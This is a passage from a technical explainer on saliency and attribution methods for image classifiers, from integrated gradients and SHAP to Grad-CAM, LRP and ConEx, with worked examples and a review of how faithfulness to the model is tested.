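$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten evenly from black to normal. In the two-patch example, the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for patch 1 at each point is $3\alpha$, so patch 1 receives $2 \int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$. Patch 2 receives $3 \int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$.

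These attributions add up to the score difference of 6, and they do so for any network with suitably well-behaved gradients. As the picture moves along the path, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total change in the score, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and they found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the score difference. Developers can compare the total with the score difference and add steps if the two are too far apart. The method needs gradients but no other access to the inside of the network.

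Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions and leaves the choice of baseline open. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture for object recognition because it contains no object and has a score near zero. But $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel, so a bird's black eye gets no credit. A grey baseline would give credit to the eye but none to feathers of the same grey. In the example, changing the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, a bird with the same clear bill but no spectacles, changes the attributions from (3, 3) to (0, 6). Both results are correct, since the first divides up the difference in score from an empty picture and the second divides up the difference from a bird without spectacles. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with this product at $x = (1, 1)$.

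The path is also a choice, since different paths give the same total but may divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But Sarpong and Commey note that it has a practical weakness, because it can pass through pictures unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

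### Hiding parts of the picture

Occlusion needs no gradients. The procedure covers one region, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ hidden})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to find which parts of a scene mattered for a classification. Covering either patch in the example lowers the score from 6 to 0, so occlusion assigns (6, 6) to the two patches.

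The classifier runs once for every position of the cover. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that means about 50,000 runs if the cover moves one pixel at a time and 784 if it moves eight. The size of the cover also affects how sharp or smooth the map is. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise.

Occlusion can also miss a feature entirely. Suppose a photograph contains two vireos, and the score is 6 if at least one is visible. Covering either bird leaves the score at 6, so occlusion assigns both birds zero importance, even though the label depends only on them. Covering a region also creates a strange picture, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like it in training.

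RISE hides many regions at once. It covers random parts of the picture, runs the classifier on each masked version, and gives every pixel the average score of the versions in which that pixel was visible. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe this as an expectation, which we can write as

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

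where $m$ is a random mask of ones and zeros and $x \odot m$ is the picture with the pixels marked zero hidden. If the masks keep each patch half of the time, patch 1 is visible together with patch 2 in half of the relevant cases, and its average score is 3. Patch 2 also gets 3. With masks that keep each patch 80% of the time, both get 4.8. An irrelevant third patch would get 1.5 under the half-and-half masks, not zero, because the other two patches are sometimes visible along with it. So only differences between regions of a RISE map mean anything.

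RISE requires only the model's scores, so it can be used on a commercial model that its owner keeps secret. Random masks also reveal some interactions that a single moving cover misses. However, RISE requires many runs of the model, and a different set of random masks gives a slightly different map.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME also runs the classifier on masked pictures, but then fits a simple formula to the results. A separate program first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar colour or texture. LIME hides random sets of them, records the scores and finds the linear formula that best predicts each score from which superpixels were visible:

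$$\min_{\phi_0, \ldots, \phi_d} \sum_m \pi(m) \Big( f(m) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i m_i \Big)^2$$

Here $f(m)$ is the score of the masked picture, $m_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if not, and $\pi(m)$ gives more weight to masked pictures that resemble the original. The fitted numbers $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d$ are the attributions. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, and it runs the classifier once per masked picture before fitting a quick regression.

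The weights strongly affect the result. The picture scores 6 when both patches are visible and 0 in the other three cases. If all four cases count equally, the best formula gives each patch 3, but predicts 4.5 for the original picture instead of 6. If every hidden patch halves the weight of a masked picture, each patch gets 4. As the weights concentrate on the original and the pictures with only one patch hidden, each patch's value approaches 6, the same as with occlusion. The result also depends on the superpixels. Chockler and colleagues note that LIME never refines them, so if a superpixel contains both the bill and a piece of branch, both will get the same colour.

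Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. For pictures, the players are pixels or patches and the payment is the score. Imagine adding the patches to the baseline picture one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of a patch is the average amount by which the score rises when that patch arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

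$N$ is the set of all $d$ patches, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the patches in $S$ are present, minus the baseline score. The fraction is the probability that exactly the patches in $S$ arrive before patch $i$. In the example, whichever patch arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 6. Each patch arrives last in half of the orders, so each gets 3.

The values always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. No other way of dividing this difference satisfies both that condition and three others: interchangeable patches get equal values, a patch that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the values for each score.

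Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet very similar conditions but can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the whole path and so determines the score. Shapley values give each input ½, because changing either one alone from the baseline leaves the score at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

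An exact calculation needs the score of every possible set of patches, or $2^d$ runs. That is about a million for 20 patches and more than 500 trillion for a 7 by 7 grid. SHAP is a family of approximations. KernelSHAP, its best-known general version, uses the same regression as LIME with the weights

$$\pi(m) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|m|}\, |m|\, (d - |m|)}$$

where $|m|$ is the number of visible patches. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the complete picture, so the fit must match both of them exactly. With those weights and all possible masks, the regression returns the Shapley values, and in practice a program samples a small part of the masks. GradientSHAP is cheaper for networks that can return gradients, because it averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from real pictures.

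All versions need a rule for filling in a missing patch. One option is to fill it from other pictures without regard to its surroundings, which may put a piece of sky in the middle of a bird. Another is to fill it with something likely to appear there given the rest of the picture. Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute over these options. Supporters of the first say that it measures what the model itself does with a feature, while the second mixes in correlations from the data. Their opponents reply that the first tests the model on inputs that never occur. For bird photographs, the second option has the drawback that a good fill for a hidden bill is another bill, so hiding the bill would barely change the score. Either choice affects the map, so a reader needs to know which one produced it.

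### Why the same picture gets different numbers

| Method | Patch 1, patch 2 | What the numbers measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | Change in the score for a slight change in the patch | 1 run forward, 1 back |
| Gradient × input | 6, 6 | The slope extended until the patch reaches zero | 1 run forward, 1 back |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | Share of the rise in score as both patches brighten together | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
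| Occlusion | 6, 6 | Fall in the score if only this patch disappears | 1 run per hidden region |
| RISE, keeping half | 3, 3 | Average score when this patch is visible | 1 run per mask, many masks |
| LIME | Between 3 and 6 each | Weight in the best-fitting linear formula | 1 run per masked picture |
| Shapley values | 3, 3 | Average rise in the score when this patch arrives | $2^d$ runs, or fewer with sampling |

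Someone who wants to know whether the label would change if a leaf covered the bill needs the occlusion result, which shows that the score would drop by the whole 6. Someone who wants to divide the score between the two features needs numbers that add up to 6, and 3 each is a reasonable division. Someone who wants to find where a small change to the photograph would affect the score most needs the gradient. Readers go wrong when they mistake one of these quantities for another, for instance by reading the occlusion result (6, 6) as shares of the score.

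Some of the agreement in the table is accidental. Gradient times input matches occlusion because this score is linear in each patch separately, and RISE matches Shapley values only because the masks keep half of the patches. Such coincidences are rare in real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend publishing every map with its baseline, path, masks and other choices. Readers could then see what a map measures, but not whether that measurement suits their purpose.

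### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping uses values from near the end of the network instead of pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. The last set of detectors produces a stack of coarse grids called channels, each with high values where its detector finds its pattern. These grids are often 7 by 7, so in a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers an area 32 pixels wide.

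Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks that finish in a particularly simple way. They average each channel over the grid, which is called global average pooling, and then add up the averages using one weight per channel for each label. The class score is

$$y = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of cells and $w_k$ is the weight of channel $k$ for the label. The formula contains only sums and fixed weights, so we can add up the channels within each cell first and the cells afterwards:

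$$y = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}, \qquad L_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

$L$ is the class activation map, and its cells add up to the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, which removes the $1/Z$.) If the final layer also adds a constant, called a bias, that constant is part of the score but not the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero. The map takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed every number in it.

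The method only works if the network ends this way. Selvaraju and colleagues report that rebuilding VGG-16, a well-known network with a different ending, raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Their own method, Grad-CAM, avoids rebuilding by replacing the weights with average gradients:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

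The ReLU function changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Grad-CAM needs access to a convolutional layer and its gradients, and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, $\alpha_k = w_k / Z$, and Grad-CAM gives the class activation map with its negative values set to zero.

A 2 by 2 grid with two channels shows what this removal does. Suppose the channels for a photograph are

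$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights for "Bell's vireo" are 2 and −1, with no bias. Each channel has an average of 1, so the class score is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$. The gradient is $2/4 = 0.5$ in every cell of channel 1 and $-1/4 = -0.25$ in every cell of channel 2. Before clipping, the map is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ at top left, $-0.25 \times 4 = -1$ at bottom right and zero elsewhere. The total is 1, the class score.

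After clipping, the viewer sees only the 2 at top left. The bottom right cancelled half of the support for the label, but in the map it looks the same as empty background. If channel 2 had been zero everywhere, the score would have been 2 and the clipped map would have been identical. Programs usually also rescale a map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A photograph with a value of 0.4 in channel 1 and nothing in channel 2 would score only 0.2 but produce the same map. The brightness of a Grad-CAM map therefore does not show how strongly the network supports the label.

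Clipping can even hide the region that decided between two labels. Let the weights for "gray vireo" be 2 and −3, which gives a score of −1 and an unclipped map of 2 and −3. The top left supports both species equally, so the entire difference between their scores comes from the bottom right, which counts less against Bell's vireo than against gray vireo. But both clipped maps show only a hot spot at the top left. To explain why the network chose one label over the other, a developer should subtract one unclipped map from the other. Here, subtracting gray vireo's map from Bell's vireo's gives 0 at the top left and 2 at the bottom right.

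Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative cells because they want only the features with a positive influence, and because negative cells often belong to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 59.7% with clipping and 75.0% without. This is a good reason to clip if the aim is to find the object, but a weaker one if the aim is to explain the score, since the test measures how well the maps mark what a person would mark.

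In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the class activation map is the class score spread over a grid, so it isn't independent evidence for the label. If a shortcut has raised the score for the wrong label, it has raised the map too, and without a bias term, any positive score guarantees at least one positive cell. A doctor who sees a high score for "pneumonia" and then a bright patch on the lung has seen the same evidence twice. The map does add location, which can reveal a shortcut such as the pond around the mallard. A hot spot on the bird makes that shortcut less likely, but it can't confirm that the bird is a duck.

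Location is also less certain than the heatmap suggests, because a cell's value can depend on pixels well outside the area it covers. In networks with more layers between the grid and the score, the Grad-CAM weights are only approximate, and the map may no longer add up to the score. Averaging the gradient over the grid also loses information, since a channel that raises the label's score in one place and lowers it in another may get a weight near zero.

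To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The combined map shows stripes and whiskers sharply. But they also found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph. Viewers can therefore learn little about the label from the fine lines, since only the blurry Grad-CAM map is specific to it.

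### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole score at the output. Each unit then divides what it has received, its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

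$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. The division repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If the network has no bias terms, every layer has the same total relevance, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. The calculation takes one backward pass, but it needs every weight and every intermediate value, and a programmer has to write a rule for each type of layer.

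The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.9, the contributions sum to 0.1, and the rule assigns the inputs 120 and −116. Bach and colleagues propose two fixes. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant. With ε = 1, the inputs get about 10.9 and −10.5, so most of the relevance of 4 is lost. The αβ-rule normalizes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that sum to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs get 8 and −4, which keeps the total at 4.

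Conservation doesn't determine which of these rules to use, as Bach and colleagues say, and people combine them. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers for microscope images of tissue, uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 for the final layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. The resulting map depends on the network, the image and the rules the researchers chose.

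Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to LRP. They build two small networks that give the same output for every input and show that LRP attributes their outputs differently. This is a defect if an explanation is about which inputs lead to which scores, because the networks don't differ in behaviour. A defender could answer that LRP is meant to describe the calculation inside the network, and that the two calculations do differ. Sarpong and Commey also list a known result that, in the common case of networks with ReLU units and no biases, LRP's ε-rule matches the simpler method of gradient times input, at least when ε is negligible.

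### Vision transformers

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others, a step called attention. The network computes the weights from the picture.

Methods that don't depend on a model's internal structure carry over to other models without changes. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's scores. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also need the derivatives of those scores with respect to the input.

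Class activation maps are harder to apply to transformers. The lists of numbers form a grid, 14 by 14 for a 224-pixel picture. If the transformer averages them before a linear layer, the cells of the map add up to the score as before. But after many rounds of mixing, the list at the position of the bill may carry information from anywhere in the photograph. Other transformers compute the score from one extra list, the class token, which doesn't belong to any square. The gradients for the squares in the last layer are therefore zero. A Grad-CAM map from that layer would be blank, so the developer has to take it from an earlier one.

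The LRP rules of Bach and colleagues cover units that add up separate contributions and then apply a function to the sum. Attention instead multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the picture, as in $x_1 x_2$. If the product is 6, conservation requires the two shares to add up to 6, but a split of 3 and 3 satisfies this as well as 6 and 0. Any extension of LRP to transformers therefore has to add a rule for products, and that rule will partly determine the map.

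Using attention weights directly as a saliency map can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against it for an older type of language network with attention, because an input can influence the output by routes other than attention. The same caution applies to transformers, where a large weight shows that a square went into the mixture, but not whether its content raised or lowered the score.

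### Recent additions

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly change what a map displays, or the model behind it, and keep the basic formulas. Chockler and colleagues replace the heatmap with a small set of pixels that is enough to get the original label when the program fills in the rest with preset values. Their tool, ReX, needs only the classifier's outputs and searches for the smallest such set it can find. In their experiments, the sets averaged 3–5% of the picture, and the set for one ladybird was less than 1%. Anyone with access to the classifier can verify the result by running it on those pixels alone. But an image can have more than one such set. In the photograph with two vireos, either bird would be enough, and a viewer who sees just one might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the other.

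Concept-aware maps try to show what a feature is as well as where it is, which was the objection that Pazzani and colleagues raised against heatmaps. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, begin with text descriptions of each class, such as "yellow beak", and use a segmentation program to find examples of each concept in pictures. The difference between the network's average response to those examples and to other segments gives a vector $v_k$ for concept $k$. The concept's map has the same form as Grad-CAM, with this vector in place of the class weights:

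$$M_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_h v_{k,h} A^h \Big)$$

The program rescales this map and multiplies it by LRP relevance, which keeps the regions where the concept is both present and relevant to the label. It then blanks out the concept's region and weights the map by the relative drop in probability. If hiding the spectacles lowers the probability from 81% to 54%, their weight is $(0.81 - 0.54)/0.81$, or one third. The final map is the sum of these weighted maps over all the class's concepts. These local maps work only for convolutional networks. For transformers, ConEx can rate how important a concept is for a class in general, but Elisha and colleagues leave open how to locate it in a picture.

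A birdwatcher would probably get more from a map labelled "faint spectacles" than from a red blur. The method is less suited to finding shortcuts, because it uses only concepts from the class descriptions and selects them partly by how well they cover the object in the picture. "Pond" is unlikely to be selected for a duck, so the method could explain a classifier that relies on water in terms of beaks and feathers.

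Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, keep the gradient formulas and change the classifier. They train it on pictures with small alterations designed to mislead it and smooth its internal grids, so that its gradients vary less between nearly identical pictures. The maps become sparser and steadier, and 65 participants rated them as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is a measure of plausibility. However, the new maps explain a different classifier, which is less accurate on ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a set of larger ones.

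## How can one tell whether a map reflects the model?

People's ratings of how trustworthy a map looks measure its plausibility, so researchers need experiments to test its faithfulness to the model. They can scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes, hide the regions the map marks and see whether the label's probability falls, or build a task where they know in advance what a correct map would mark.

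Comparing a map with a box that a person drew around the object does not test whether the map is faithful to the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced the random-masking method of that name, describes a hypothetical classifier that labels a picture "car" because of the road. A faithful map would mark the road and score poorly for missing the car.

### Scrambling the model

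Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reason that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should at least change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomized networks block by block, starting at the output end, and computed a new map after each step. Inception v3, a widely used photograph classifier, took 17 steps to randomize completely.

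Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient is passed back through the network, produced maps that did not change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, did not change either.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several of the network's blocks were randomized, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs, but the maps still looked similar when they ignored the signs. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map even if the gradient is noise. A viewer who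 sees the values without their signs could mistake a randomized network's map for the trained network's.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures that looked much like some of the saliency maps.

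A later rerun of the test, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that methods using unmodified gradients produce different maps when the model's weights are scrambled. Other researchers have disputed what the test shows about the methods that fail it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the pictures used. If a picture contains one digit on a black background, a correct map marks the digit, but the map of a random network may do the same. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked just the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. This shows that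 guided backpropagation can depend on what the model has learned. The method may still be unreliable for an ordinary photograph of one bird, because a random network may give nearly the same map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless map can pass. A common measure of similarity between two maps, the structural similarity index, multiplies a term for brightness by this one:

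$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated random noise, the covariance is about zero and the term is small. The maps then count as very different, which is a good result in this test. Noisy methods such as plain gradients therefore have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

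Scrambling also leaves some of the model's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed partly the same. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to establish whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass. *REPEAT* (2024) describes a newer variant that compares the complexity of maps from a trained and a random network. Pure noise should score poorly on this variant, because it is equally complex for both networks.

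### Removing and restoring pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests, which change the picture and leave the model unchanged. For deletion, a program removes pixels in the map's order of importance, runs the classifier after each step and plots the probability of the original label. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For insertion, the program starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first. The probability should rise quickly if the map is good, so a higher score is better.

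Suppose a photograph of a vireo is divided into four equal patches showing the bill, spectacles, branch and sky. One map ranks them in that order, and removing them one after another lowers the probability from 0.81 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.22. A second map ranks the patches in reverse, and the probability goes from 0.81 to 0.80, 0.78, 0.30 and 0.05, which gives an area of 0.58. The first map has the smaller area because it ranks highest the patches that the classifier's prediction depended on most.

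Elisha and colleagues recently tested their ConEx method on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Grad-CAM scored 54.92 on insertion and 12.68 on deletion, while ConEx, the best method, scored 59.21 and 8.34. If we read these areas as percentages, the label's average probability during deletion was about four points lower with ConEx than with Grad-CAM. Another table in the paper gives values for the same setting that differ by at most 0.15.

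Like occlusion, deletion creates pictures unlike the training data, so the probability may fall just because the holes confuse the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval region restored on a plain background can look like a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they used constant grey, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) instead uses the dataset's average colour for both tests, in 100 steps.

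The choice of fill can affect which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six methods changed with the fill. However, Elisha and colleagues report in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the trends stayed the same when they tried black pixels, blur, noise and other fills.

Their two papers nevertheless rank integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in opposite orders by deletion score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ConEx paper gives integrated gradients the better score, 11.54 against 12.74 for Grad-CAM, while *Rethinking Saliency Maps* gives it the worse one, 18.45 against 14.73. Differences in masking or in the versions of the methods may be responsible. Either way, a lead of a point or two in one paper isn't a stable fact about a method.

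The two scores can also favour different kinds of map. In the ConEx paper, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on deletion but scored lower on insertion (49.12 against 54.81). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where secondary details help build up the object. It argues that deletion is the better score because its early steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

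The tests can give very different results for the same method. Guided backpropagation did badly when Binder and colleagues randomized networks, but it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. This may be because guided backpropagation traces the outlines of objects, and blurring the object in an ordinary photograph will hurt almost any classifier that recognises it. A map could then score well by finding the object, without revealing anything specific to the model. Including an edge detector in the comparison would show how much of a score comes from the picture alone.

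Some researchers build maps to score well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimizes the area under the insertion and deletion curves. It evaluates methods with two kinds of perturbation because earlier work found the scores sensitive to such settings. When a map is optimized for a score, a good result shows that the optimization worked, so the map also needs a different test.

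### Planting the answer

Nobody knows which features a classifier uses in an ordinary photograph, so researchers can instead design a task that a network can solve in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The pictures were the same, so a faithful method should mark the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did so in the examples shown.

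FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird pictures, makes such tests possible on a larger scale. Researchers can remove a bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail without leaving a grey hole, and measure how much each part matters to the classifier. Elisha and colleagues used 500 of these pictures in the ConEx paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 for covering all the important parts, 0.56 for covering only important parts and 0.68 for distinguishing between classes. ConEx scored 0.78, 0.64 and 0.92 on the same measures. But the researchers had given ConEx the five body parts as its concepts, so it had a list of the possible answers from the start.

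Planted tests work only if the network has learned what the designer intended. Geirhos and colleagues' network, for example, was meant to classify stars and moons by shape but used their position instead. Designers therefore need to check that the network uses the planted feature, for example by moving or removing it, before they blame a map for missing it. The espresso network was right only about 77% of the time, so what a correct map should show is less certain for it than for the digit networks.

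A planted rectangle is also an easy case, because it has clear edges and sits apart from the other object. A real shortcut may be a slight tint or blur across the whole picture, and a method that finds rectangles may still miss it. Finding a feature that the researchers planted is also easier than discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

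Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer a person's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount, such as whether the predicted probability of disease would change if the watermark on an X-ray were lighter.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score (or the average score over several baselines). It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

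The proof rests on a simple idea. Suppose the score depends on a single input $x$, the baseline is 0 and the picture has $x = 2$. Completeness then forces the attribution to be $f(2) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. Here are three possible models:

| How the score changes as $x$ grows from 0 | Attribution at $x = 2$ | Effect of a slight increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays there | 1 | None |
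| Rises steadily, as $x/2$ | 1 | Score rises |
| Rises to 2 at $x = 1$, then falls by 1 per unit | 1 | Score falls |

Someone who sees only the attribution of 1 can't tell these models apart. Sundararajan and colleagues used the example in the first row to argue against plain gradients, which are zero there. Zero is a poor answer to their question of why the score is higher than at the baseline, but it is the right answer to whether a slight change matters.

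The general theorem makes two assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about, as a black picture usually does. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with suitable bends outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Now let a user apply any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the model has one behaviour or another. Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct verdict among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among models with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

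$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

No rule can guarantee better results than guessing, since tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the score, and the model may still use a feature whose attribution is zero.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three standard sets of small pictures, with ten networks for each. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. This is a severe test, since people read maps by region and a single pixel seldom matters much. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so reading a map by region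 doesn't guarantee that it reflects the model either.

The theorem doesn't rule out attribution in every case. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. Plain gradients provably answer the question for small enough changes to the input. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness, such as occlusion and RISE, though this isn't evidence that they are reliable.

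The remaining option is to test the model directly on altered inputs. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ to changes of up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying $n$ random changes never raises a false alarm, and detects a real response with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

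With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for a 92% chance with one pixel. Ten pixels that may change in any combination require roughly 20,000. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so searching a whole photograph this way is infeasible. An auditor who already suspects the watermark can instead paint it out, run the classifier again and compare the two probabilities. This test needs no attribution method, but it shows only whether that change matters on that X-ray.

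### Where, what and compared with what

Pazzani and colleagues object that a heatmap shows where a feature is but not what it is, and the same objection applies to the deletion test. A grey patch over a vireo's bill hides its thickness, colour and texture together, because they occupy the same pixels. To find out which one matters, a developer has to change one and keep the others, for instance by recolouring the bill without altering its outline, and then run the classifier again.

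Concept-aware maps add a name to the highlighted region, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill in the ConEx paper. But ConEx measures the concept's importance by blanking out its region, which removes the beak's shape as well as its colour, so a large drop in probability is stronger evidence for "beak" than for "yellow".

A map also depends on the comparison behind the question. The softmax formula gives the ratio of two probabilities as

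$$\frac{p_\text{dog}}{p_\text{cat}} = e^{z_\text{dog} - z_\text{cat}}$$

so the choice between the labels depends only on the difference between their class scores. Suppose an animal's fur adds 3 to both scores, while its long snout adds 2 to "dog" and takes 1 from "cat". A map for "Why a dog?" should give the fur 3 and the snout 2. A map for "Why a dog and not a cat?" should give the fur 0 and the snout 3. If the program shows only the first map, a viewer may conclude that the fur decided the matter, although it favoured neither animal.

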